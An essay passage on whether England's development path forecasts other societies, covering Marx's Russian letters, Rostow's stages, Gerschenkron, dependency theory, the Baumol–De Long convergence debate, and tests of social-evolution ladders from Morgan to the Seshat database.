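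In that reply, *Letter from Marx to Editor of the Otecestvenniye Zapisky* (1877), he says that his chapter on the origins of capitalism traces only how it emerged from feudalism in Western Europe. His counterexample is ancient Rome, where peasants lost their land while a few owners built up large estates and fortunes in money. He thought English capitalism had begun in roughly the same way. But the landless Romans became an idle crowd instead of wage workers, and the economy came to depend on slaves. He concludes that similar events led to completely different results because the historical circumstances differed.

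In 1881, the revolutionary Vera Zasulich asked Marx whether the Russian peasant commune was doomed. He replied, in *Marx-Zasulich Correspondence February/March 1881*, that he had expressly limited the "historical inevitability" of the process to Western Europe. There, one kind of private property had replaced another, as capitalists took over from small owners who worked for themselves. Russian peasants had never owned their land privately, so *Capital* gave no reason to think the commune would either survive or disappear.

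The drafts of Marx's letter contain a more general argument. Communal property had existed all over Western Europe and had died out everywhere there, which looks like good evidence that it would die out in Russia too. In the second draft, Marx accepts that this would happen if Russia were isolated. But Russia could trade with countries that had already industrialised. It had acquired almost at once the banks and credit companies that the West took centuries to develop, and it could use machinery without spending generations inventing it. Marx concludes in the first draft, in *Letter to Vera Zasulich, March 8, 1881*, that everything depends on the commune's historical context.

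The remaining forecast was that if Russia became capitalist, it would first have to turn a large part of its peasantry into wage workers. In the second draft, communal property has to be abolished first, while in the first draft nobody needs to abolish the communes by decree, because taking too much from the peasants would drive them off the land anyway. Russian history fits the first draft better. Industry grew very fast in the 1890s, while the communes still existed, and the government only began to break them up in 1906.

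### Did Marx change his mind?

In *Marx's late writings on Russia re-examined*, Anderson (2007) describes two camps. Teodor Shanin, Haruki Wada and James White think Marx changed his mind, believing in a single path of development in 1867 and rejecting it in 1877. Derek Sayer and Philip Corrigan think the late letters mostly clarify how *Capital* should have been read all along. Anderson finds both views one-sided and prefers Raya Dunayevskaya's view that Marx was working out new paths to revolution without abandoning his analysis of Western Europe.

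Pires (2021), in *Marx and history*, says that people who read Marx as a believer in one fixed sequence most often cite two early sources. These are the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 and some newspaper articles on India from 1853, in which Marx expected British railways to bring modern industry. Pires thinks that anyone who reads Marx can easily refute this interpretation. That claim is too strong, because the 1853 articles do sound as if Marx believed in a fixed sequence. McLellan (2018), in *Marx, 1917, and Asiatic Societies*, dates the change in Marx's view to the late 1850s. This would explain the early texts, but it makes the unqualified sentence of 1867 harder to explain, unless Marx was thinking only of Germany and its neighbours.

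Marx changed the sentence in the French edition before Mikhailovsky's article appeared, which is the best evidence that he at least came to see it as misleading. Musto (2025) goes further, arguing that Marx, unlike many of his followers, avoided economic determinism. But Marx didn't give up forecasting. According to Anderson, Marx and Engels wrote in 1882 that the commune could be the starting point for communism if a Russian revolution set off a workers' revolution in the West. The Western revolution never came, so the forecast was never tested.

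### Rostow's take-off

The American economic historian W. W. Rostow revived the idea of a common path in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), which he subtitled "A Non-Communist Manifesto". He proposed five stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Traditional society | Most people farm, and output per person has a low ceiling |
| Preconditions for take-off | Farming, transport and finance improve, and an effective national state forms |
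| Take-off | Investment roughly doubles as a share of income, and some modern industries grow rapidly |
| Drive to maturity | Modern technology spreads to most of the economy, over about 40 years |
| High mass consumption | Production shifts towards services and durable goods such as cars |

Rostow dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802, Germany's to 1850–73, Japan's to 1878–1900 and Russia's to 1890–1914. He thought India and China had begun theirs in 1952. He treated the take-off as a sharp change that took two or three decades, after which growth became more or less automatic.

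Unlike Marx, he gave a number that others could check. During take-off, productive investment was supposed to rise from about 5% of national income to more than 10%. The reasoning was

growth of income = share of income invested / extra capital needed per unit of extra income

Rostow took 3.5 as a typical value for the bottom of the fraction. An economy that invests 5% of its income then grows by 1.4% a year, and a population growing at 1% to 1.5% a year uses up nearly all of that. If it invests 10%, income grows by 2.9% a year and income per person by 1.4% to 1.9% a year, which would at least double income per person over 50 years.

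Simon Kuznets, who had done much to develop national income statistics, compared the scheme with historical data at a conference in 1960. He pointed out that if the investment share doubles and the capital needed for each extra unit of output stays the same, the growth rate of national income must double too. In the countries with usable figures, he found neither jump in the decades Rostow had picked. Investment had mostly risen gradually, over much longer periods. Kuznets also complained that the stages overlapped. Rostow's preconditions included improvements in farming and transport that could also belong to the take-off, so two historians could date the same country's take-off differently.

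Britain itself fits Rostow's account poorly. Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, cites estimates by Charles Feinstein in which investment fell from 14% of British output to 10% between 1801 and 1810, the decade after Britain's supposed take-off, then returned to 14%. Growth in output per worker nonetheless rose from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.4% a year over the next three decades. Feinstein may not define the investment share as Rostow does, so their levels aren't strictly comparable, but a fall is still the opposite of the change Rostow described.

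Rostow replied that a take-off begins in a few leading sectors, such as cotton in Britain or railways in the United States, and that national totals can hide their transformation because they include the rest of the economy. Baumol's evidence gives this some support. He notes that the early Industrial Revolution was mostly confined to textiles, and cites an estimate that English income per person grew by only about 0.3% a year during the revolution's first half-century.

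The reply gives up the measurement that made the theory testable. Nearly every growing economy has a sector growing faster than the others, and a historian who knows the outcome can always pick one and call it the leader. Robert Fogel tested one such claim in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by estimating what it would have cost to move the same goods by canal, river and wagon. He concluded that without railways American national product in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower, so it is hard to argue that the country couldn't have industrialised without them.

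### What latecomers did instead

Alexander Gerschenkron thought Rostow had misunderstood the preconditions. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that late industrialisers often lacked things England had, and found substitutes for them. The further behind a country was when it started, the more its industrialisation would differ from England's. It would grow in a faster spurt, build larger plants, concentrate on heavy industry and rely more on a powerful institution to raise money.

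Capital is Gerschenkron's main example. English manufacturers could start small. Baumol, drawing on the historian David Landes, says that a 40-spindle spinning jenny cost perhaps £6 in 1772, and that a few hundred pounds was enough to set up a textile business. Owners could raise that from family or trade and expand out of profits. By the time Germany industrialised, the most promising industries were railways, coal and steel, which needed far more money than a typical family had. Gerschenkron argued that large German banks filled the gap by making long-term loans, helping firms issue shares and putting their own people on company boards.

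Russia was poorer still, and its savers and businessmen trusted each other too little for banks to do the same job. In Gerschenkron's account, the state did it instead. In the 1890s it taxed the peasants heavily, built railways, and bought the rails and locomotives from Russian factories, often at generous prices. Once industry had grown, banks could take over some of the state's role, and Russia began to look more like Germany in the years before the First World War.

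This theory still uses England to make forecasts, but it predicts how other countries will depart from England's path. That is a big improvement on expecting them to repeat it, and the theory fits some cases that Gerschenkron didn't use. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, South Korea's government controlled the banks and directed cheap loans to firms that met export targets, as Alice Amsden describes in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989).

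His own examples have held up less well. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 1996 that the big German banks mostly served large companies with tradable shares, and that these companies were a small part of German industry and funded much of their investment from profits. Paul Gregory's 1982 reconstruction of Russian national income suggests that peasants were consuming more in the decades when the state was supposedly squeezing them to pay for industry. These findings weaken his account of how the substitutes worked more than they weaken his observation that late industrialisers were different.

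The argument also risks being circular. If a country industrialises without good banks, a historian can look for whatever else provided the money and call it a substitute. To make a forecast, Gerschenkron would have needed to say beforehand which substitutes were available to a country and when they would fail. Most poor countries in 1960 had a state, for example, and many of those states tried to speed up industrialisation without much success.

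### When leaders change the conditions

Gerschenkron thought that latecomers benefited from the leader's technology. Dependency theorists, many of them Latin American, answered that the leader could also make it harder for others to industrialise. When England industrialised, it faced no established industrial power selling cheap cloth around the world. By 1880, according to figures Baumol gives, the United Kingdom supplied 43% of the world's manufactured exports, and any new manufacturer had to compete with it.

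Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist who worked for the United Nations, argued in 1950 that poor countries were being steered into exports with poor prospects. They sold food and raw materials and bought manufactures. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, while workers and firms in industrial countries take much of the gain from higher productivity as wages and profits instead of lowering prices. A ton of wheat or copper would therefore buy fewer and fewer machines. Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang later estimated that prices of primary commodities fell by about 0.5% a year relative to manufactures between 1900 and 1986, or about 35% in total.

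In 1966 Andre Gunder Frank made the strongest claim, that the rich countries had once been undeveloped but never underdeveloped, because trade and conquest by richer countries had caused underdevelopment. On this view, a poor country in 1960 wasn't at an earlier point on England's path. Frank predicted that such countries would do best when their ties to the rich ones were weakest, as in Latin America during the Depression and the world wars.

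Marx had noticed something similar. In the first draft of his letter to Zasulich, he was hopeful about the Russian commune partly because Russia, unlike the East Indies, had not fallen to a foreign conqueror.

Frank's prediction did badly, as South Korea and Taiwan went on to grow extremely fast while selling much of their output to rich countries. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto had already offered a more careful version in 1969, in which dependent countries could industrialise, but the results varied with their internal politics and their relations with foreign companies. That version is easier to defend, partly because it rules out much less. The basic objection still stands, because a theory that takes the first country's record as a template leaves out that country's effect on all the others.

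### Baumol's sixteen countries

If latecomers can borrow technology, they should grow faster than the leaders and gradually catch up, which economists call convergence. William Baumol tested this with Angus Maddison's data on 16 industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. In 1870, an hour of work in Australia, then the leader, produced about eight times as much as an hour in Japan, which was last. In 1979, Japan was still last, but the leader, now the United States, produced only about twice as much per hour.

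The line that best fitted all 16 countries was

growth rate = 5.25 − 0.75 × ln(output per hour in 1870)

with the growth rate in percent a year and an R² of 0.88. If one country started out twice as productive as another, its growth would be 0.75 × ln 2, or about 0.52 percentage points a year, slower. After 109 years, its lead would have shrunk from 100% to about 13%. One number from 1870 seemed to predict most of a country's next century, whatever its government did.

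Baumol's preferred explanation was that industrial countries share the benefits of each other's inventions and investment, though he didn't think policy was irrelevant. When a car maker in one country finds a better method, its foreign competitors have to copy it or find an alternative, and those furthest behind have the most to learn. A country that makes no cars benefits much less.

Baumol also acknowledged the pattern's limits. With data for 72 countries between 1950 and 1980, the relationship disappeared, and the fitted line sloped slightly upwards. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.302 to 0.129 among the industrial countries, but rose from 0.103 to 0.112 among the poorest and barely changed for the world as a whole. He suggested that there were several "convergence clubs" and that the poorest countries were largely excluded from them.

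### De Long adds the countries that fell behind

In *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, De Long (1988) accepted the arithmetic but objected to the list of countries. Maddison had deliberately studied successful economies. A country that was poor in 1870 could get onto his list only by growing quickly, while a country that was fairly rich in 1870 and then stagnated was left off. Selecting countries by their outcome all but guaranteed a finding of convergence.

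The income figures in De Long's February 1988 draft, in 1975 dollars per person, show what was missing. Each pair below consists of a country on Maddison's list and one that wasn't:

| Country | On Maddison's list? | 1870 | 1979 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | 881 | 7,527 | 8.5 times |
| Argentina | No | 762 | 3,119 | 4.1 times |
| Norway | Yes | 665 | 6,475 | 9.7 times |
| Spain | No | 728 | 4,246 | 5.8 times |
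| Italy | Yes | 746 | 4,424 | 5.9 times |
| Ireland | No | 656 | 3,491 | 5.3 times |

Nobody could have predicted from the countries' incomes in 1870 which member of each pair would end up richer. Canada and Argentina were both large, thinly populated exporters of farm products, and both attracted many immigrants and substantial foreign investment. By 1913, British and French investors had put £86 per person into Canada and £54 into Argentina, compared with about £1 in Japan. The comparison also counts against simple versions of dependency theory, because Canada relied on foreign capital and commodity exports too. Argentina was still richer than Sweden in 1913, although Rostow dated Sweden's take-off to 1868–90 and Argentina's to 1935.

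De Long chose a new sample using information available in 1870. He included countries that were at least as rich as Finland that year, which removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain, bringing the total to 22. He then regressed growth in log income between 1870 and 1979 on log income in 1870. In this regression, a slope of −1 means that a country's relative income in 1870 does not predict its relative income in 1979, and a slope of 0 means that the 1870 income gaps lasted.

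The slope was −0.995 for Maddison's 16 countries, which means almost complete convergence, and −0.566 for the 22, which means about 43% of an initial gap would remain.

Some of the remaining convergence was probably an illusion too, because errors in the 1870 figures create false convergence. If a country's income actually grew eightfold, but historians underestimated its 1870 income by 20%, it will appear to have started poorer and grown tenfold. When De Long allowed for errors as large as the other unexplained variation in growth, the slope became +0.110, with a standard error of 0.283, leaving no sign of convergence.

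The choice of sample therefore explains a good part of Baumol's result. Bad data explains much of the rest, though the size of the correction for it depends on an assumption. The slope is also very sensitive to single countries. With the same correction, it becomes −0.314 if Japan is added back and +0.769 if Australia is dropped.

A simpler test compares the spread of incomes directly, without a regression. Among Maddison's 16 countries, the standard deviation of log income fell from 0.411 in 1870 to 0.145 in 1979. Among De Long's 22, it rose slightly, from 0.315 to 0.329. Random errors in the 1870 data would exaggerate the early spread and make a fall more likely, so the lack of a fall among the 22 is harder to dismiss.

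The economist Paul Romer had already raised this objection, and Baumol replied in a footnote that countries chosen for their wealth in 1950 or 1960 still converged, though less strongly. That is evidence of convergence after the war, but not over the whole century, and De Long reports that Baumol accepted his basic criticism. Even Maddison's successful countries converged mostly late in the period, and the standard deviation was still 0.355 in 1913.

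De Long's most useful point for forecasters is that there will always be good reasons for failure, so a forecast that works only for countries without any has little value. Historians can explain why each of the seven added countries fell behind, with causes ranging from Soviet occupation to the political power of landlords. Which countries count as failures also depends on the end date. Ireland counted as one in 1979, but it has since become one of Europe's richest countries, at least on official figures.

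### Convergence with conditions attached

The standard growth model never promised that all countries would reach the same income. If y is a country's income per person, adjusted for the general advance of technology, and y* is the level its own saving, population growth, education and institutions can sustain, the model says roughly that

growth rate of y = λ × (ln y* − ln y)

where λ is the speed of adjustment, which economists have often estimated at around 2% a year. Suppose two countries both have an income of 10, but one is heading for 40 and the other for 12. With λ at 2%, the first grows by 2.8% a year to begin with and the second by 0.4%. Both are converging, and the gap between them is getting wider.

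Economists call this conditional convergence. Barro and Sala-i-Martin found that economies converged slowly, and that a broad sample of countries gave similar results once the study controlled for proxies for differences in y*. A poor country tends to grow faster than a rich one if the two are otherwise alike.

Whether convergence appears then depends on which conditions researchers control for. In De Long's 22 countries, with the correction for bad data, it reappears with a slope of −0.599 if he controls for whether a country was a democracy between 1950 and 1980. But growth affects which countries become stable democracies, so this control reintroduces knowledge of the outcome. When he used democracy in 1870 instead, the slope was +0.164 and the convergence vanished again. Controlling for a country's main religion in 1870 did produce convergence, with a slope of −0.470, but De Long doubted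 that the link between Protestantism and growth would last, given how fast Japan and Italy were growing.

Parts of an economy may converge under fewer conditions than the whole. Direct evidence has been scarce, but as Herrendorf (2026) recounts in *Unconditional convergence in manufacturing*, Dani Rodrik reported in 2013 that manufacturing productivity was converging fairly strongly across many countries, including developing ones. A country with few factory workers would gain little from this.

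Whole economies may also need fewer conditions to catch up than they used to. Mendez, in *Converging to Convergence*, compares the slope of growth on initial income with and without a control for democracy. The two slopes differed by 0.44 in 1985 but by only 0.04 in 2005, when they were −0.767 without the control and −0.807 with it. By 2005, poor countries were catching up on average, whatever their institutions, but very slowly. If those slopes are in percentage points of growth a year, a country with half the income of another would grow about half a point faster, and the proportional gap would take around 90 years to halve.

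Under conditional convergence, Marx's 1867 claim still holds for the direction of development. Countries tend to move towards the income that their own circumstances can support, and latecomers can move faster because others have already developed the technology. But nobody can work out that income for another country from England's history. An economist forecasting Argentina's next century in 1870 would have needed to know how Argentina's institutions and investment would change.

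## Ladders of social evolution and how they were tested

Around the time Marx drafted his reply to Zasulich, he was taking notes on *Ancient Society* (1877), by the American lawyer Lewis Henry Morgan. Morgan thought that every people climbed a ladder from "savagery" through "barbarism" to "civilisation", terms that anthropologists have long since dropped. His ladder covers the whole of human history, whereas Rostow's stages cover a few centuries of economic growth.

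Anthropologists could compare hundreds of societies, while economists arguing about England had a few dozen countries. The societies of the Americas had also developed almost entirely apart from Europe and Asia for over ten thousand years. In principle, this allows a much better test of whether one society's path predicts the paths of others.

### Morgan's seven periods

Morgan marked the start of each period with a new skill or invention:

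| Period | Begins with | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower savagery | The first humans | None surviving |
| Middle savagery | Fishing and the use of fire | Australians, most Polynesians |
| Upper savagery | The bow and arrow | Athapascans of the Hudson's Bay Territory |
| Lower barbarism | Pottery | Iroquois |
| Middle barbarism | Domestic animals in the Old World, irrigation and building in adobe or stone in the New | Village peoples of New Mexico, Mexico and Peru |
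| Upper barbarism | Iron smelting | Greeks of Homer's age, Germans of Caesar's time |
| Civilisation | A phonetic alphabet and written literature | Ancient and modern literate nations |

Morgan had almost no archaeological evidence for the early periods, so he used the comparative method, which treats living societies as surviving examples of earlier stages and arranges them in order. He had studied the Iroquois closely, and he used their clans to work out how the ancestors of the Greeks and Romans had lived. He accepted the gap of more than two thousand years because he considered a society's date immaterial to comparing its condition with another's. He justified the method by arguing that people everywhere have the same kind of brain and similar needs in similar conditions, and that their institutions grew from a few shared beginnings.

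Morgan compared Australians, Iroquois and Romans, but the comparison could only show how they differed. To conclude that the Romans' ancestors once lived like the Iroquois, he had to assume the common path he wanted to demonstrate.

Morgan acknowledged exceptions. The ancient Britons had iron, but he placed them in middle barbarism because they had got it from more advanced neighbours and their institutions lagged behind. He accepted irrigation in place of domestic animals and carved hieroglyphs in place of an alphabet. Each substitution is reasonable, but the more of them he allowed, the harder it became for any society to count as evidence against his sequence. His markers also grouped societies strangely, putting the Inca empire on the same level as the villages of New Mexico.

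Morgan estimated how long the periods had lasted by comparing what people achieved in each. Assuming humanity was 100,000 years old, he assigned 60,000 years to savagery and 5,000 to civilisation. These figures were guesses, though he was right that the pace had increased.

### Boas on like results from unlike causes

Franz Boas (1896) attacked the method in *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology*. He agreed that distant peoples had independently developed similar customs, and that laws of cultural growth exist. But he objected to the assumption that the same custom always has the same cause and therefore the same history.

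Clans were his best example. Several Navajo clans had formed when independent groups joined, while clans on the North Pacific coast had formed when growing tribes split up, yet the results looked identical. Geometric designs could start as pictures that artists gradually simplified, as by-products of a technique, as symbols, or as geometric patterns. People wore masks to hide from the spirits of disease, to impersonate spirits, to commemorate the dead or to act out myths.

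An observer who finds a tribe with clans therefore can't infer what came before them, or tell whether more mergers or more splits will follow. Because so many routes lead to clans, the observer can forecast that a tribe without them may well develop them, but not which stages it would go through first.

Boas wanted anthropologists to reconstruct the histories of small areas before comparing them. According to Graber's *The Concise Evolutionary Essays*, Boas's students remained averse to proposed stages, and Marvin Harris later argued that the reaction had gone too far. Harris had a point, because Boas would not accept a grand system of evolution without proof that a custom could not have developed in any other way. That standard is right for a claim that all societies must follow one sequence, but too strict for a claim that most do.

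### Steward, Sahlins and Service

Julian Steward tried to keep comparing societies without placing them all on a single ladder. In a 1949 essay he compared the first civilisations of Mesopotamia, Egypt, northern China, northern Peru and Mesoamerica. He proposed that farmers in dry regions had taken up irrigation, which fed larger populations and required somebody to organise the work. In his account, priests filled that role first, and warrior rulers took over once the good land ran out. He called the approach multilinear evolution because he expected societies in other environments to develop along other lines.

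Steward's version was easy to test because he had specified the conditions under which it should hold, and it partly failed. The archaeologist Robert Adams found that large, centrally run irrigation works in Mesopotamia came after cities and states, so they can't have caused the first ones. And the Maya built cities in a rainforest.

Marshall Sahlins and Elman Service offered a different compromise in *Evolution and Culture* (1960), which distinguished two kinds of evolution. Specific evolution is the way each society adapts to its own surroundings, and it branches like a family tree. General evolution is the rise in the overall level of development, which they measured partly by how much energy a society harnesses. The most developed society of one age need not be the ancestor of the most developed society of the next.

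Service predicted from this that the better a society has adapted to its current way of life, the less likely it is to make the next big advance, because it has more to lose by changing. Egyptian scribes, for example, kept their hieroglyphs for about two thousand years after Semitic-speaking people in contact with Egypt had used some of the signs to create an alphabet. On this view, the leading society's record is a poor basis for forecasting the next stage of general evolution, because that stage will probably begin in another society.

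But the distinction makes general evolution hard to refute, because its defenders can assign any society that departs from the sequence to specific evolution. Service also proposed a new ladder in 1962, from bands to tribes, chiefdoms and states. According to *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, critics complained that it grouped enormously diverse societies into only four classes, while others kept it as a useful framework.

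### Popper's trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people searching for a law of social development confused laws with trends. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he defined a law as a claim about what happens whenever certain conditions hold, and a trend as a description of what has happened over a particular period. A trend lasts only while its conditions do, and one that has lasted thousands of years can reverse within a decade.

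Popper saw human history as a single process. He compared looking for its law to watching one caterpillar, where even the most careful observation won't reveal that it will become a butterfly.

A famous population forecast shows the danger. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to estimates of world population covering about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)<sup>0.99</sup>

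The curve fitted well, and they said it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if population kept growing as it had. The date was partly a joke, but it had a serious point. The curve gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. The trend depended on large families, and from the late 1960s birth rates fell fast enough to slow the world's population growth.

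The obvious reply to Popper is that engineers and doctors make conditional forecasts all the time. Population forecasts also support this reply. In 1958, the United Nations forecast a world population of 6.3 billion for 2000, using assumptions about future births and deaths in each region. This was much closer to the actual figure than the curve's prediction because demographers already knew that birth rates tended to fall after death rates did.

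Popper accepted forecasts like this one but objected to treating a trend as if it depended on no conditions. A forecaster must therefore name the conditions and find separate evidence that they will last. Popper also argued that nobody can predict future knowledge in detail, because a person who could would already have it. This argument rules out describing next century's inventions, but not estimating how often people will make them.

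The caterpillar comparison is weaker when there are several cases to compare. If societies on separate continents went through similar changes, the similarities are evidence that more than chance was involved. From the 1960s onwards, researchers tried to measure how similar the changes were.

### Scale analysis

Robert Carneiro borrowed a technique that the sociologist Louis Guttman had developed for opinion surveys. Researchers mark in a table which traits each society has, then sort the societies and traits so that the marks form a staircase. In a perfect scale, any society with a given trait also has all the more common ones. Carneiro's best-known study, from 1970, covered 100 societies and several hundred traits.

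Five of Morgan's markers are enough to illustrate the method:

| Society | Bow | Pottery | Farm animals or irrigation | Iron | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australians, 18th century | no | no | no | no | no |
| Athapascans, 18th century | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Iroquois, 16th century | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Inca, 15th century | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Germans, 1st century BC | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
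| Romans, 1st century BC | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maya, 15th century | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hawaiians, 18th century | no | no | yes | no | no |

(The Hawaiians' "no" for the bow follows Morgan's statement about Polynesians in general.)

The first six rows form a perfect staircase. The Maya had writing without iron, and the Hawaiians raised pigs and irrigated their fields without pottery. Guttman's measure of fit is

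reproducibility = 1 − errors / (societies × traits)

Two of the 40 entries would have to change to make the pattern perfect, so reproducibility is 95%, and researchers usually accept scores above 90%. But that score should be compared with the 70% that guessing the more common answer for every trait would achieve. A high score can also hide a serious error. Hawaii had powerful chiefs and tens of thousands of farmers, but the perfect pattern closest to its own is "no" on all five traits, the same as for Australian foragers.

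Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Universal Patterns in Cultural Evolution*, applied scale analysis to two worldwide samples of archaeological traditions and to some well-known archaeological sequences. They found the evidence generally consistent with universal sequences. They also found signs of "punctuated" change, in which societies acquired several traits in a burst. The bursts could still follow a common order, but the traits within each burst would have less of one.

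A scale built from data for a single date can put things in the wrong order. Suppose a survey of households today found that almost every home with a landline also had a mobile phone, but many with a mobile had no landline. The scale would be nearly perfect, with mobiles as the early stage and landlines as the later one, even though landlines came first by about a century.

Graves, Kobrin and Graves (1969) made this objection in *Historical Inferences from Guttman Scales*. They compared Carneiro's reasoning to a discredited rule that the most widespread traits must be the oldest. Their criticism applies fully to studies of living societies, but it is weaker against Peregrine and colleagues because an archaeological sequence records which trait appeared first in a given place. Peregrine (2004) gives the same reason for comparing archaeological cultures through time.

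### Seshat's nine characteristics

The largest test so far is *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018). It draws on Seshat, a database that research assistants compile with the help of historians and archaeologists. The researchers divided the world into ten regions and chose three locations in each, where centralised societies had appeared early, late or in between. At each location they recorded every polity (an independent political unit, from a village to an empire) that existed at the turn of a century, starting as early as 9600 BC and ending by 1900, which gave them 414 polities.

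They combined 51 variables into nine characteristics:

- the polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest city
- the number of levels in its administration, army, religion and settlements
- its government, such as whether it had full-time judges and soldiers
- its infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts and money

Turchin and colleagues then looked for principal components, as Epoch AI did with benchmark scores. The first accounted for 77.2% of the variance, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally. If every pair of n characteristics has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

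share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With nine characteristics, a share of 77.2% corresponds to a correlation of 0.74. The actual correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.88.

They also ran the regional equivalent of a leave-one-lab-out test, predicting each characteristic of the missing region's polities from the other eight. Their measure of accuracy was

ρ² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

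A perfect prediction gives 1, and a prediction no better than the average gives 0.

| Region left out | Median ρ² | Lowest ρ² | Polities |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.91 | 0.79 | 11 |
| South America | 0.74 | −24.57 | 5 |
| Africa | 0.72 | 0.37 | 41 |
| Southwest Asia | 0.71 | 0.19 | 39 |
| East Asia | 0.70 | 0.30 | 34 |
| Central Eurasia | 0.63 | −0.38 | 9 |
| Europe | 0.53 | −0.31 | 43 |
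| South Asia | 0.46 | −0.05 | 12 |
| Oceania and Australia | 0.14 | −3.21 | 1 |
| Southeast Asia | 0.08 | −4.27 | 8 |

The North American result is the most impressive, since its societies had no part in the histories of the Old World polities that make up most of the rest of the data. But it covers only 11 polities, and in South America the squared error for one characteristic was over 25 times what it would be from guessing the average. Like Amin's test of AI models, this one doesn't include dates, so it can't be used to predict what a society will be like a century later.

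### Disputes over the data

About 3,700 of the 21,000 values were missing. Turchin and colleagues estimated them using equations fitted to the known values, added random variation, and repeated this 20 times. Dropping incomplete cases would have removed nearly half the sample and left a single observation for Oceania and Australia. The test by region used only the 203 polities with complete data.

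Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe questioned the filled-in values and proposed adding population density. Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered in *Reply to Tosh et al* that few of the filled-in cases were implausible and that the results held under different ways of handling the missing data. They added that density is hard to interpret because a small, simple society can be densely populated where food is plentiful.

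That is a fair reason to leave density out of a measure of complexity, but it also suggests that density varies partly independently of complexity. The number of dimensions depends on which characteristics researchers include. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, note that the Seshat team chose characteristics one would expect to rise together. The Aranda of Australia have very complicated rules about who may marry whom, which none of the nine characteristics would capture. Turchin and colleagues reply that a list biased towards some traditions would have produced weaker correlations across regions. This answers the objection that the list favours Europe, but not that it favours states.

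The choice of societies also affects the correlations. A sample chosen to range from villages to empires will show high correlations, because almost everything differs between a village and an empire. An earlier study by Garry Chick found a substantial second component. Currie and colleagues attribute it to his sample, which was mostly small-scale societies and separated farmers from foragers.

Historians have attacked a later Seshat paper more severely. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, criticised the data behind its claim that complex societies came before gods who punish wrongdoing. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020) defended their procedures in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*. Other researchers then found that the paper had treated missing evidence for such gods as evidence that they were absent, and its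 authors retracted it in 2021. The retraction doesn't refute the 2018 study, which handled missing values much more carefully, but it shows how much the handling of missing values can affect results.

### Galton's problem

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented statistics on about 350 peoples to a meeting in London. In 65 of them, husbands lived permanently with the wife's family. Tylor found that 14 of these 65 also had a custom of avoidance between the husband and his in-laws, compared with the eight or nine he would have expected by chance. Francis Galton, who was chairing the meeting, asked how many of the peoples were independent. If several had copied both customs from the same neighbour, or inherited them from the same ancestors, Tylor had counted one case several times.

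A standard formula gives a rough idea of the damage. With n societies in groups of m, and a correlation of r between members of a group, the sample contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent societies. Seshat's 414 polities come from 30 locations, an average of 13.8 each. Each polity resembles the one before it, so r must be high. If it is 0.8, the 414 polities are worth about 37, and that still treats the 30 locations as independent of one another. Rome and Persia traded and fought with their neighbours for centuries.

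For some questions there are even fewer independent cases. According to Turchin and colleagues, people invented writing independently in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica, and everyone else in those regions could learn it from others. There are therefore about three cases for testing whether large states tend to invent writing.

Researchers can reduce the problem by spacing out their samples or by modelling descent and distance directly. The Seshat team chose scattered locations partly for this reason. Leaving whole regions out of the fitting and testing on them also helps, though equations fitted to Southwest Asia already reflect a good deal about Europe because the two regions' histories are connected. Boas stated in 1896 that historically connected cases must not count as independent evidence.

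### Order and cause

A single strong component gives no information about the order in which societies changed, because the calculation ignores dates, and shuffling them would not change the result. Two hypothetical societies might both climb from 0 to 10 in size and record-keeping, alternating single steps in each, with one always starting with size and the other with record-keeping. Across all 42 points on the two paths, the first component accounts for 98.7% of the variance, even though the societies took each pair of steps in opposite orders. Both paths run close to the same diagonal, and the component measures only how far along it each point lies.

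Shin and colleagues make a similar point with a sine wave example, in which the first component captures 98% of the variance but misses the wave completely. They then looked for a pattern in Seshat's second component, which accounts for only 6% of the variance. On average, polities first grew mainly in size, then improved their writing, texts and money, and then grew in size again. They suggest that a polity can grow only so far before it needs better ways to handle information.

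This is evidence of an average order, but the middle phase was nearly universal only in the Old World locations, and the six American ones mostly didn't follow it. Individual polities also varied most in that phase. The later convergence may simply mean that large states had reached the top of scales designed for pre-industrial societies.

*The two types of society* (Miranda and Freeman, 2020) sorted 271 Seshat societies into two broad types with five clusters between them. The two types look like support for stages, but they could partly reflect when the records begin. Shin and colleagues traced a similar split in the data to a statistical artefact that arises when researchers combine histories that start at different dates and levels.

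The component doesn't identify a cause either, because different causes can produce the same component. Suppose population and texts have a correlation of 0.74. Large populations might need written records, or written records might allow rulers to govern more people. Something else, such as war, might drive both, and a correlation of 0.86 with each would be enough, since 0.86 squared is about 0.74. Conquerors might also bring their scribes. The survival of evidence could contribute too, because historians know more about societies that wrote things down.

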